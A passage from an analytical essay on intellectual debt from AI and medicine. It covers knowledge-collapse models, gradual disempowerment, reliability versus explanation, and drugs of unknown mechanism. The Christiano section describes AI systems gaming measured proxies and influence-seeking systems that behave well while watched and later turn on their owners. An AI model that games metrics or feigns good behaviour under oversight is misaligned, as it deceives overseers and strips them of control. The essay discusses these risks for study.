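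Even if the model were entirely right, it would describe cognitive debt, which the unknown mechanism of modafinil does not increase. Meng's remedies, such as professional exams taken without AI and a tax on AI use, would preserve skills that people already have, but would not by themselves produce explanations that nobody has found.

### When debt is worth taking on

People in Meng's model borrow partly because others bear some of the cost. *Strategic Technical Debt* (Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari, 2026) describes borrowers who are right to take on debt even when nobody else bears any of the cost. Its example is a start-up that does not yet know whether anyone wants its product. The start-up can build the software properly at a cost of *C*ᵣ, or quickly at a lower cost of *C*ₛ and face a repair bill *D* later. It pays that bill only if the product succeeds, because if the product fails it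 throws the code away.

The quick version therefore works like a call option, a contract that lets its holder buy something later at a fixed price without obliging them to. Building quickly is the better choice when

*C*ᵣ − *C*ₛ > δ[*pD* + (1 − *p*)ΔΠ]

Here *p* is the chance of success, and δ (no longer the rate of forgetting) discounts later costs. ΔΠ is the extra value that the start-up could salvage from well-built code after a failure. Suppose the proper version costs 100, the quick one costs 40, the repair would cost 120, and the product has a one in five chance of success. Without discounting, the quick version saves 60 now and adds an expected repair bill of 24. But if well-built code would be worth 50 more to the start-up's next project after a failure, the expected later cost of the quick version rises to 64. That is more than the 60 saved, so the start-up should build properly.

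Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari also find that accumulated debt makes it harder for a start-up to move from experimenting to expanding. In their illustrative calibration, which is not based on data, a start-up with little debt should expand once it is 57% sure of its product, but one with a lot of debt should wait until it is 88% sure.

They call debt "toxic" if it can do damage whether or not the product succeeds. A security hole is toxic because an attacker can use it during the experiment. Intellectual debt can be toxic or non-toxic. A laboratory with hundreds of candidate drugs would waste money by working out how each one works before knowing which ones helped patients. But once people are taking a drug, an unforeseen interaction can hurt them at any time.

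A country also cannot abandon a technology that its banks and hospitals use as easily as a start-up can abandon its code. Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari mention "contagious debt", which becomes harder to repair as other parts of the program come to depend on the shortcut. This kind of compounding would make Zittrain right, but they leave it out of their equations. Their model gives a good reason to take on debt while the technology is easy to abandon, but it is little help in understanding what happens once abandoning it becomes hard.

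### Knowledge collapse

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) is more closely related to the question of missing explanations. It distinguishes general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. A doctor needs both to choose a treatment.

When a doctor works through a difficult case, she learns about her patient and also adds a little to what all doctors know. She does all the work, but other people get almost all the benefit of that added knowledge. If an AI system gives her accurate advice about the patient, she has less reason to work through the case herself, so she adds less to general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues assume in their basic model that the AI adds no general knowledge to make up for the loss.

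They measure general knowledge as a precision, *X*, which is higher when people can estimate the state of the world more accurately. It changes from one generation to the next as follows:

1/*X*′ = 1/(*X* + λ*Ie*) + Σ²

Each of the *I* people who share knowledge makes an effort *e*, and each unit of effort adds λ to general knowledge. Σ² measures how quickly the world changes and makes old knowledge out of date. People make more effort when general knowledge is high, because it makes their own findings more useful, and less when AI advice is accurate.

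The outcome depends on the elasticity of effort, ε, which measures how much people reduce their effort when it becomes less rewarding. The critical value is 4, at which halving the reward would cut effort to a sixteenth of its original level.

The number 4 comes from comparing the effort people make with the effort needed to keep knowledge from shrinking. When general knowledge, *X*, is close to zero, the effort needed is proportional to *X*², while the effort people make is proportional to *X* raised to the power ε/2. If ε is 6, halving *X* cuts the effort needed to a quarter but the effort people make to an eighth, so knowledge keeps falling. If ε is 2, the effort people make only halves, so knowledge recovers.

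Below the critical value, better AI still reduces general knowledge, but the level settles above zero wherever it starts. Above the critical value, a society that starts with too little general knowledge eventually loses all of it and does not recover, and more accurate AI raises the starting amount needed to avoid this. Once the AI's accuracy passes a further threshold, general knowledge eventually disappears from any starting point.

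Each person still acts sensibly and, at first, makes better decisions. Long-run welfare therefore tends to rise and then fall as the AI becomes more accurate. The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, summarizes the resulting policy as a temporary moratorium on such AI to rebuild public knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy.

A regulator setting the cap would have little room for error. In societies where the trap exists, and when very many people pool their knowledge, the best accuracy is at least 80% of the accuracy that causes complete collapse, and nobody has measured that threshold. Improving how people share what they learn looks like a safer policy, since it always raises welfare in the model.

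The model by Acemoglu and colleagues also depends on the assumption that advice about a particular case is worthless without general knowledge. Zittrain's worry about intellectual debt starts from the opposite observation, that modafinil keeps patients awake although nobody knows how. The model's equations imply that if advice had even a little value by itself, people would make some effort even with no general knowledge left. Knowledge then could not fall to zero, though it could still fall a long way.

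### Doubts about the collapse

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, accept that people produce too little shared knowledge when they do not benefit from it, but doubt that collapse will follow. Their strongest objection is that nobody has measured the elasticity on which that prediction depends, and they expect it to vary a lot. Doctors and engineers, for example, may keep learning even when a machine answers well, because they have licences, reputations and lawsuits to think about.

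They propose to measure the response by comparing teams that get AI assistants at different times. But they define elasticity as the response of effort to the AI's accuracy, while the critical value of 4 concerns the response of effort to its reward. Even a good estimate of their elasticity would therefore not directly show whether a profession is above or below 4.

Kallel and El Louadi also object that AI can add to general knowledge. They cite AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein shapes any biologist can use. Acemoglu and colleagues partly anticipated this objection in an extension of their model, where AI generates some knowledge without human effort and the collapsed society therefore keeps some knowledge. AlphaFold is also an awkward counterexample for anyone concerned about explanations, because its predictions are useful facts about proteins but don't explain how the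 system arrived at them.

Another objection is that earlier technologies raised similar concerns. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates feared that writing would make people forgetful, and later generations worried about printing and the internet. Kallel and El Louadi think this history should make people more sceptical of the latest alarm, but they concede that AI may be different because it can do the reasoning as well as store the results.

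Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that every generation in the model consists of identical people and disappears before the next one arrives. Real generations overlap, so older people can teach younger ones, and Robbins argues that including this overlap would change the results about stability. How much the teaching would help depends on whether the older people keep practising, since a senior doctor who has relied on the same AI for ten years may have less to teach.

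The best evidence for the mechanism comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. According to Kallel and El Louadi, the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites and to places where access to ChatGPT was restricted. These figures don't show whether programmers are learning less together or have moved the same discussions to private chats and company wikis.

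### Knowledge that narrows

Shared knowledge could also become less varied without disappearing. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) takes this idea from Peterson and quotes Peterson's definition of knowledge collapse as a "progressive narrowing over time" of the information available to people. If most people get their answers from a few language models that tend to agree, unusual ideas may survive in libraries but fall out of use.

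*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares local AI systems, trained on data from nearby people or about one topic, with a single global system. Replacing the local systems with the global one worsens people's learning about at least one thing. If a system updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves learning across a wide range of conditions.

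*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) summarizes a study of Rogers' paradox by Collins and colleagues, whose simulation let people learn from an AI system that itself learns from the population. In Rogers' paradox, copying takes less effort than learning for oneself, but a population that copies ends up no better off because copied answers go out of date. The paradox disappeared when people whose copied answer had failed could work out a new one for themselves. This only helps if people notice the failure and still have the skill to find a new answer, and that skill shrinks in Meng's model.

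### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control of society without a sudden AI takeover. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy.

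If AI can do the work more cheaply, each of these institutions has less reason to care what people want. Companies that keep people in charge lose business to companies that don't, and countries face similar pressure from their rivals. People lose their wages and with them their influence as consumers. A government funded by taxes on AI companies may resemble a state that lives on oil revenue and can ignore its citizens.

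These losses reinforce one another. Companies can spend their profits on lobbying against rules that would protect workers. Giving everyone an income from the state would help with poverty but would also make citizens depend on a government that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people may eventually be unable to secure even what they need to survive.

In this account, missing explanations are mostly a result of the problem. Markets become too fast and complicated for people to follow, AI systems write laws that only AI systems can interpret, and officials need more AI to review AI decisions. Missing explanations help cause the problem in only one part of the account, where Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could oversee AI workers that act too fast and on too large a scale.

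Little of the rest depends on intellectual debt. If every AI system came with a perfect explanation of how it worked, an accountant could still lose her job to AI, and her government would then collect less tax from her. Voters and regulators might notice the danger sooner, but a company that took the time to read the explanations could still lose to a competitor that did not.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the scenario is too mechanical because it includes plenty of feedback that makes things worse but none that makes them better. People organize, form coalitions and fight over new technologies, and may start well before a technology arrives because they react to what they expect it to do. He makes the same objection to Kasirzadeh's scenario, in which many smaller harms from AI, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, wear society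 down until it collapses.

Jedlička's criticism is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. They argue that economic pressure would also weaken the politics and culture people would need to resist. But neither side estimates how strong these forces are, and Jedlička shows only that the slide is not inevitable, not that it is unlikely.

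### Getting what you measure

Kulveit and colleagues cite Paul Christiano on the difficulty of oversight. Missing explanations matter much more in *What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by Christiano, then an AI safety researcher at OpenAI, than in theirs. He starts from the fact that machine learning is good at achieving goals people can measure. A police force that wants less crime can train a system to reduce reported crime, but the system might do so by discouraging victims from reporting crimes.

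At first people would notice such failures and choose better measures. Christiano expected this to become harder as the systems grew more capable and society more complicated. People would see good figures for profit, health and safety, but would gradually lose the ability to tell whether the figures still meant anything.

The essay also describes a faster disaster. Training might produce some systems that seek influence, because behaving well while people are watching is a good way to gain it. If society came to rely on many such systems, a shock such as a war could make many of them fail or turn against their owners at once, and people might be unable to recover.

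A good explanation of the systems would help against both dangers. It could reveal that the police system was lowering reports instead of crime, or that another system was behaving well only for show. But officials have often chased misleading targets that everyone understood, because their budgets depended on the numbers. Knowing more about the software would not give officials in that position a reason to change course.

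The economist Robin Hanson objected that people have always hired agents who know more than they do, such as lawyers and doctors. Economists have studied these relationships for decades, and he saw little evidence in their work that cleverer agents lead to disaster. The comparison is reassuring as long as an outsider can judge the agent. A client with a bad lawyer can consult another lawyer, but a second AI system may share the first one's flaws.

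### The cost of complexity

Societies have also collapsed for reasons that did not involve machines. The American anthropologist Joseph Tainter proposed a general explanation in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). Societies solve problems by becoming more complex. They add officials, specialists, armies and infrastructure, all of which require labour and energy. The early additions tend to be the most useful. For example, a first irrigation canal may greatly increase a valley's harvest, while the tenth may add barely enough to justify its upkeep.

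As the returns fall, a society has to spend more just to maintain itself. Its reserves run down until it cannot afford to deal with an invasion or a run of bad harvests that it would once have survived. Tainter's main example was the western Roman Empire, which had to keep paying for its army and administration after conquests stopped bringing in wealth. Emperors covered part of the cost by putting less silver in their coins, which were nearly pure under Augustus but only a few per cent silver by the late 260s.

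Tainter's theory does not require anyone to be ignorant of how things work. The Romans could have understood every office in their administration and still have been unable to pay for it. The theory is also difficult to test, because there is no agreed way to measure a whole society's complexity or the return on it, and because historians who already know that a society collapsed can usually find something it spent too much on.

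Intellectual debt could raise or lower these costs. A model that nobody can explain may do an administrator's work for a fraction of her salary, which makes complexity cheaper. But a hospital with many such models may have to test each new one alongside those it already uses, so the cost of testing can rise while the benefit of each extra model falls. Tainter's later work suggests that this need not end in collapse. He described how the Byzantine Empire, after losing its richest provinces in the seventh century, survived by becoming simpler and cheaper to run. A hospital could do the same by retiring some of its models, provided its staff could still do the work those models did.

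## Whether tested reliability can replace explanation

A hospital can test a model that nobody can explain, and if the model does well enough, the missing explanation may not matter much. Several philosophers and scientists take this view. If they are right, good testing would make most intellectual debt harmless.

### Medicine often works without theory

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine rightly puts proven accuracy ahead of explanation. He starts with Aristotle, who noticed that people with long experience often get better results than people who know only the theory. Someone who has learned that chicken keeps people healthy will do more good than someone who knows that lean meat is healthy but not which meats are lean.

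Structural engineers usually know both that a design works and why, because they understand loads and materials well enough to predict how a bridge will behave. Doctors rarely know both, since they prescribe some drugs without knowing the mechanism, and their beliefs about mechanisms have often misled them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible made cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed this was false. Many people also expected large doses of vitamins to prevent cancer. But researchers stopped one trial early because, among people at high risk of lung cancer, those who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed more lung cancer and died more often than those who did not.

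London concludes that a careful trial is usually better evidence than a theory, and that insisting on a simpler but less accurate model can kill patients. He would restrict each model to the tasks researchers have validated it for, much as a drug's label lists the conditions it treats. He would also compare models with doctors in trials and keep checking the models as hospitals change.

His examples show that a good trial is better than a bad theory, but not whether having a good theory as well would add much.

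### When people may believe a computer

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, make a more general argument about computer simulations, which may run through more steps than anyone could check. They hold that a scientist is still justified in believing the result if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it gives correct results most of the time. They call this view computational reliabilism and adapt it from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who compared a reliable process to a good espresso machine. A bad machine may make a good cup by luck, but a good machine that makes one will probably make another.

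Scientists can support a claim that a simulation is reliable by checking that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements. They can also build a different simulation and see whether it gives the same result. For example, two very different simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy agreed closely on when it would peak, although one estimate of the share of people affected was 5–10% higher. Durán and Formanek also count the record of which techniques have worked before, and expert judgement, which they consider weak evidence by itself. Unlike Goldman, they expect scientists to give reasons for trusting these methods too, and they admit they cannot say where that chain of reasons ends.

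Scientists can check a simulation program against its equations because they chose those equations. Nobody wrote down the rule that a trained model follows, so engineers mostly have to check the model against more examples.

Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, extends computational reliabilism to machine learning but requires more than a good test score. In 2016, Wu and Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish people convicted of or wanted for crimes from everyone else. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had apparently found a real pattern in the original photographs.

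Durán still thinks this program's output doesn't justify believing that a person is a criminal. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and the program used no knowledge of either. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West of the University of Washington suggested that the program's score may have come from detecting smiles, since the non-criminals in the examples Wu and Zhang published seemed to be smiling slightly.

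Durán's verdict is sensible, but reaching it requires some knowledge about crime. Someone without that knowledge could judge only by the score. In this form, computational reliabilism lets people do without an explanation of the program as long as they understand the subject. People who understand the subject less will find it harder to recognise when an impressive score is meaningless.

Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, objects that a device's reliability also depends on its internal features. A year of good timekeeping is some reason to trust a clock, but only someone who opens it can see that a spring is about to break.

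### Trusting people who cannot explain themselves

Vijay Pande, an investor and former Stanford chemistry professor, argued in The New York Times in 2018 that human experts are black boxes too. A doctor can name some of the symptoms behind her diagnosis, but she can't retrace how years of training and thousands of patients led her to it.

The reasons people give may be wrong. In an experiment psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it had mattered, nearly all said it had not.

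People also depend on knowledge they do not have. The philosopher John Hardwig called this "epistemic dependence" in 1985 and gave the example of a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work. He thought it was often more rational to trust others than to think for oneself. Nobody understands a whole economy either. The economist Friedrich Hayek pointed out in 1945 that when tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it, although most of them do not know why it is scarce.

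The user of an opaque system also cannot check most of what she relies on, but the cases differ when somebody asks for reasons. One physicist could explain the detector and another the statistics, and a mine manager could say that his mine had flooded. With a trained model, usually nobody can say why it gave a particular answer. A doctor's reasons may be partly invented, but if she mentions a shadow on a scan, a colleague can look for it.

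Koskinen argues in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI Based Science* that this is a problem for the usual philosophical picture of science as a network of researchers who trust one another. The economy is not an entirely reassuring comparison, since most economists failed to foresee the 2008 financial crisis even though specialists understood many of the parts involved.

### When there is no simple theory to find

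David Weinberger, who writes about technology and philosophy, suggests that some regularities may be too complicated for any simple theory. Suppose 20 yes-or-no factors affect whether patients recover. If each factor changes the odds separately, 21 numbers describe the whole pattern, one for each factor and one as a starting point. If every combination has its own effect, describing the pattern takes 2²⁰ (1,048,576) numbers. A computer with enough data could use them to make good predictions, but no doctor could keep them all in mind.

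Nobody knows how much of the world is like this. A system can be very complicated in detail and still follow a simple law. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, too many to track, yet a short formula relates its pressure, volume and temperature.

If Weinberger is right, looking for a theory would sometimes be a waste of time. But that would not make the systems any safer, and people would have to keep relying on tests.

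### What 3,000 successes show

Suppose a hospital tests a model on 3,000 independent cases and the model makes no mistakes. If the model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, this is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A worse model would be less likely to pass, so the hospital can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1 in 1,000. When there are no failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives roughly this upper limit.

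A test showing that a model probably fails no more than once in 1,000 uses may be good enough for one hospital. But a model that a national health service uses a million times a year could pass the same test and still fail about 1,000 times a year. To lower that limit to one failure in a million uses, the service would need about 3 million trials without a failure.

The trials also have to be independent. If the 3,000 scans came from only 30 patients, and the model tended to get all of a patient's scans right or all of them wrong, the test would count as little more than 30 independent trials. The hospital could then rule out only failure rates above about 10%.

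The limit also holds only while the mix of cases stays the same. Suppose the model always fails on one unusual type of scan, which makes up 1 in 1,000 cases. The model has a 5% chance of passing the test, because there is a 5% chance that none of the 3,000 test cases are of that type. If the hospital then buys a new scanner and the unusual type becomes 1 in 10, the model will fail at least 10% of the time. The limit would still be correct for the old scanner but would not apply to the new one.

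In *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that opaque models need to meet a higher standard of outside testing when they carry "inductive risk", the risk of harm from accepting a wrong conclusion. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would be excellent for a program that suggests pizza toppings but terrible for one that lands aircraft.

### When conditions change

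The philosopher Paul Humphreys objected to judging a system only by how often it errs, because a single error can be bad enough to destroy trust in it, even if it barely affects the error rate. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, accepts that this is a serious challenge but thinks people can often suspend their trust instead of withdrawing it for good. For example, a face-recognition program that worked well before the pandemic might misidentify people in masks. Border guards should then stop relying on it until people stop wearing masks or engineers adapt the program.

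This works for masks because anyone can see why covering a face would matter. But the program might also depend on the lighting or how a camera compresses its pictures. Without an explanation, the guards can't list the changes that should make them stop relying on it.

Durán also discusses the first Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up soon after launch in 1996. Its guidance system reused software that had worked on Ariane 4. On the new rocket's different flight path, a value for horizontal velocity exceeded 32,767, the most the software's 16-bit number could hold. Engineers could read and explain this code, but that did not prevent the accident. Still, anyone who had compared the limit with the new flight path could have predicted the failure, while no number of successful Ariane 4 launches would have revealed it.

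People can get some warning without a theory by monitoring a system's mistakes. If a hospital checks 500 cases a day and the error rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the staff will go from finding one mistake every two days to five a day, and they should notice within a week. But this depends on learning the right answers quickly. A model that predicts who will be alive in ten years could be wrong for years before anybody knew.

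In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that a good explanation has "reach", meaning that it solves problems beyond those it was created to solve. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter is in the underworld. Three thousand Greek winters would not have refuted the myth, but it suggests that winter comes everywhere at once, which is false. The tilt of the Earth's axis also explains the Greek winter, and someone who understands it can work out that Australia has summer at the same time without ever having been there.

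In an earlier book, Deutsch imagined an oracle that could predict the result of any experiment but explain nothing. It might predict that a spaceship would explode on take-off, but its engineers still wouldn't know how to prevent the explosion. This example may understate the oracle's usefulness, since the engineers could test thousands of designs on it, and people can sometimes improve a technology without understanding it. But a ship with 20 parts and ten options for each has 10²⁰ possible designs, so some understanding of which ones to skip would be very useful.

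### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks a model can often be both accurate and understandable. She argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions call for models interpretable from the start, meaning simple enough for people to follow. She distrusts software that tries to explain an opaque model afterwards, because an explanation that matches the model only 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten. If the explanation always matched, the original model would be unnecessary.

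One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. It can use more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin and her colleagues found three rules that were about as accurate. The rules predict a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. A defendant can check whether the court got his age or record wrong, which is much harder with a secret formula.

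If an interpretable model is equally accurate, London's objection to simpler models does not apply. Rudin's case for interpretable models is strongest for data such as ages and blood pressures, which already mean something to people. For photographs, nobody has found short rules that do as well as a large network.

London and those on Rudin's side of the debate draw different lessons from a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. The computer scientist Rich Caruana and his colleagues found that patients with asthma seemed less likely to die than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to send home might have sent home some of the patients who most needed help. The researchers therefore preferred a model they could read and correct.

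London replies that the prediction was accurate. Asthma patients did die less often under the usual care, and the model could have helped doctors find patients who needed more than the usual care. But doctors couldn't tell from the data who would be safe without it.

He is right, but the example also counts against relying on accuracy tests. A test on other records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the prediction about asthma, because those patients had received intensive care too. London calls for trials in which doctors act on a model's advice, and such a trial could have revealed the danger, but patients might have died in it. The researchers noticed the problem without such a trial because another model trained on the same data consisted of rules they could read.

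London also warns that interpretable models can mislead people into treating a correlation as a cause. The rule about young men doesn't explain why they are arrested, and it wouldn't help anyone design a programme to keep them out of trouble. An interpretable model shows how its predictions change with its inputs, but people still need a causal theory to know what will happen when they intervene.

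### Where reliability is enough

Reliability alone can justify using a program that checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. Doctors can establish the right answer for thousands of patients, clinics can keep using the cameras they tested the program with, and a specialist can examine anyone it flags. The clinics also need to recheck a sample of the patients it clears, because otherwise nobody would notice the cases it missed. Blackman reaches a similar position in a 2025 review of the debate in medicine, finding a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously but not against all unexplained medical AI.

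Reliability alone can't justify using an opaque system to run a nuclear plant through an emergency, because there are too few real emergencies to test it on and a single failure could be disastrous. It also isn't enough when attackers can choose the inputs, since they will look for cases the tests missed, or in a parole decision, where the prisoner needs reasons he can challenge. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* adds that the people responsible for a system can't simply assume its results are correct when an error could have serious moral and legal consequences.

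Testing systems one at a time can't justify connecting them either. A hospital whose 40 models have each passed 3,000 trials has good evidence about each model by itself. But the models form 780 pairs, as did the 40 AI agents that shared a database. Testing every pair as thoroughly would take 2.34 million trials and would still leave larger combinations untested. Separate tests can put an upper limit on *h*, the harm that each technology adds by itself, but they can't show that the total harm stays at *hN* once the technologies affect one another.

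## The historical record: medicines, scurvy and a lost weapons material

Medicine is the best place to check whether testing has kept intellectual debt harmless. Doctors have prescribed unexplained drugs for centuries, and researchers can count how many there are on regulators' lists of approved drugs. For most other technologies, we have only individual stories.

### Aspirin

Felix Hoffmann, a chemist at the German company Bayer, made pure aspirin in 1897, and Bayer began selling it two years later. Bayer had sold it for 72 years before anyone could explain how it worked. The British pharmacologist John Vane made the main discovery in 1971, when he showed that aspirin stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances that promote fever and inflammation and make nerves more sensitive to pain. He added aspirin to ground-up guinea-pig lung, which normally makes prostaglandins, and found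 that it made less at higher doses. Zittrain dates the explanation to 1995, which would make the gap 96 years. His date may come from a Chicago team's work published that year, which described the structure of the enzyme that aspirin disables and showed where the drug attaches.

Vane's account was a real explanation because people could make predictions from it. Prostaglandins also protect the stomach lining, and a closely related substance helps blood to clot, so one mechanism explained the pain relief, the stomach trouble and the bleeding. In the early 1990s biologists found that the enzyme has two main forms, one that protects the stomach and another more involved in inflammation. Drug companies then designed painkillers that blocked only the second.

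One of these was rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx. It was easier on the stomach, but in a long trial patients taking it had 1.5 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patient-years, compared with 0.78 for patients taking a placebo. Merck withdrew it in 2004. The pharmacologist Garret FitzGerald had suggested in 1999 that blocking only the second form might make clots more likely. The explanation of aspirin had therefore led to both a dangerous drug and an early reason to worry about it, but it took a large trial to confirm the danger.

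People also discovered one of aspirin's worst dangers without being able to explain it. In the early 1980s, American researchers noticed that children who took aspirin for flu or chickenpox were more likely to develop Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that damages the brain and liver. Health officials warned parents, and reported cases in the United States fell from 555 in 1980 to no more than 36 a year from 1987. Nobody has yet fully explained aspirin's role in the illness.

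### General anaesthesia

In October 1846 the dentist William Morton gave a patient ether for an operation in Boston. Almost 180 years later, scientists still cannot fully explain how anaesthetics make people unconscious.

Scientists have explained part of how general anaesthetics work. Around 1900 Hans Meyer and Charles Overton separately noticed that the better a substance dissolves in olive oil, the less of it is needed to anaesthetise an animal. For decades many scientists took this as evidence that anaesthetics work by dissolving in the fatty membranes of nerve cells. In 1984 Nicholas Franks and William Lieb showed that anaesthetics could act directly on a firefly protein with no fat present, at about the concentrations that anaesthetise animals. Researchers have since identified proteins in nerve cells through which several anaesthetics act, but they still disagree about how those effects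 cause a loss of consciousness.

Meanwhile, anaesthesia became much safer. In a 2012 *Lancet* review of 87 studies, Daniel Bainbridge and colleagues found that deaths caused by anaesthesia alone fell from 357 per million anaesthetics before the 1970s to 34 per million in the 1990s and 2000s. Better monitoring probably explains much of the improvement. An anaesthetist watches the patient's oxygen, breathing and heartbeat throughout the operation and can change the dose within seconds.

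Anaesthesia has also failed in the way Zittrain fears, with a well-tested technology going wrong in an unusual case. In 1960 Michael Denborough, a doctor in Melbourne, treated a student with a broken leg who was more afraid of the anaesthetic than of the injury, because ten of his relatives had died after being anaesthetised. The student nearly died too. He had malignant hyperthermia, an inherited condition in which common anaesthetic gases make the muscles overheat. If such a reaction occurs once in 50,000 operations, there is a 94% chance that it won't occur in a trial of 3,000 patients.

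Doctors first recognised the condition from family histories. Research on pigs with the same problem later led them to dantrolene, a drug that stops the reaction, and deaths became far less common. To achieve this, doctors needed to know something about what was going wrong in the muscles, but they did not have to explain unconsciousness.

### How many medicines nobody can explain

Researchers usually count a medicine as unexplained if it has no known target, which is the molecule, normally a protein, that a drug acts on to help the patient. Earlier reviews had found no target for 7% of approved drugs and no well-defined mechanism for up to 18%. *Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes* (Gregori-Puigjané, Setola and colleagues, 2012) found that these figures were far too high.

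They began with 1,382 approved drugs, of which a standard database listed 127 without a target. They set aside 49, mostly drugs that are applied to the skin, are used for diagnosis, or act on something other than a protein. For the remaining 78, they used software that compares a drug's chemical structure with substances known to act on more than 2,500 targets, then searched the literature for evidence. After this work and an update to the database, only 13 drugs still had no sensible target.

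Most of the missing explanations had therefore already been published but were not in the database. Anyone who uses existing databases to draw up Zittrain's balance sheet could make the same mistake and count something as society's debt when somebody can already explain it.

The share of unexplained drugs depends heavily on which drugs researchers include:

| Count | Drugs | No known target | Share |
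|---|---|---|---|
| Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues, main list | 1,382 | 13 | 1% |
| Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues, worldwide list | 1,431 | 44 | 3% |
| Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues, further drugs sold worldwide | 839 | 216 | 26% |
| Santos and colleagues, mainly US-approved | 1,669 | 91 | 5% |

The third row covers drugs missing from the main database, so scientists have probably studied them less. The last row comes from *A comprehensive map of molecular drug targets* (Santos, Ursu and colleagues, 2016), which combined the work of three teams. Its figure is higher than the 1% in the first row, but the two counts used different drugs and rules, so the difference doesn't show that the debt grew between 2012 and 2016.

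A drug with a known target may still lack an explanation of how it works. The label of dronedarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats, lists its mechanism as unknown. When Santos and colleagues compared several databases' records of the drug, one listed a single protein, another listed 18 and marked the role of every one as uncertain, and a third named no main target. Modafinil blocks a known protein but also lacks an explanation. Counts of drugs with no known target therefore probably understate the intellectual debt.

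*The clinical trials puzzle*, a 2023 analysis of drugs in trials, counted a target as primary only if the data recorded what the drug does to it, such as blocking or activating it. Under this stricter definition, only 57% of the drugs with targets had a primary one. Many of those drugs are still experimental, so the figure is not an estimate for approved medicines.

Some recorded explanations are also wrong. The standard database listed the nausea drug benzquinamide as acting on histamine and muscarinic receptors. Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues found no direct evidence for this, and in their tests the drug barely affected either. It did bind to dopamine receptors, which other nausea drugs act on. A balance sheet of intellectual debt would have listed the drug as explained, although nobody had found the right explanation.

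### Medicines that researchers find by their effects

Researchers can look for a drug in two main ways. In phenotypic screening, they try many substances on cells or animals and keep the ones that help. In target-based discovery, they choose a protein that they think matters in a disease and look for something that acts on it. Phenotypic screening is more likely to create intellectual debt, since it can find a drug that works before anyone can explain why.

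In 2011, Swinney and Anthony studied 75 drugs approved between 1999 and 2008 that were the first to work in a new way. According to *Complementary Approaches to Existing Target Based Drug Discovery*, they found that phenotypic screening produced 28 of the drugs and target-based discovery produced 17. But a later study by Eder and colleagues, covering 113 such drugs from 1999 to 2013, credited 78 to target-based discovery and only eight to phenotypic screening.

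Part of the difference comes from classification. Eder and colleagues included 33 biological drugs, such as antibodies, in the target-based total and put 25 drugs that chemists had developed from substances with known effects in a separate category. Sadri (2023), in *Is Target-Based Drug Discovery Efficient?*, looked at the origins of all approved drugs, going back 150 years, and traced only 9.4% of the small-molecule ones to target-based tests. That set of approved drugs includes many that chemists found before anyone could test a substance on an isolated protein.

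None of these figures measures how much intellectual debt remains, because Swinney and Anthony could only classify a drug as working in a new way if somebody had identified how it worked. Sometimes that explanation came quickly, but *Brief Overview of Approaches and Challenges in New Antibiotic Development* reports that scientists often worked out the mechanisms of mid-twentieth-century antibiotics many years after approval.

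Companies that start with a theory may also have the wrong one. *Measuring drug target success*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that drugs often turn out to work differently than researchers thought, but that nobody takes a developer seriously without a proposed mechanism. That pressure could encourage research, but it could also fill the record with plausible stories like the one about benzquinamide. Requiring an explanation first might also keep useful drugs from patients. *Old methods for new drugs*, a Project Syndicate commentary on Swinney and Anthony's results, says that the move towards choosing targets first had not made the industry more productive.

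### Whether unexplained medicines do more harm

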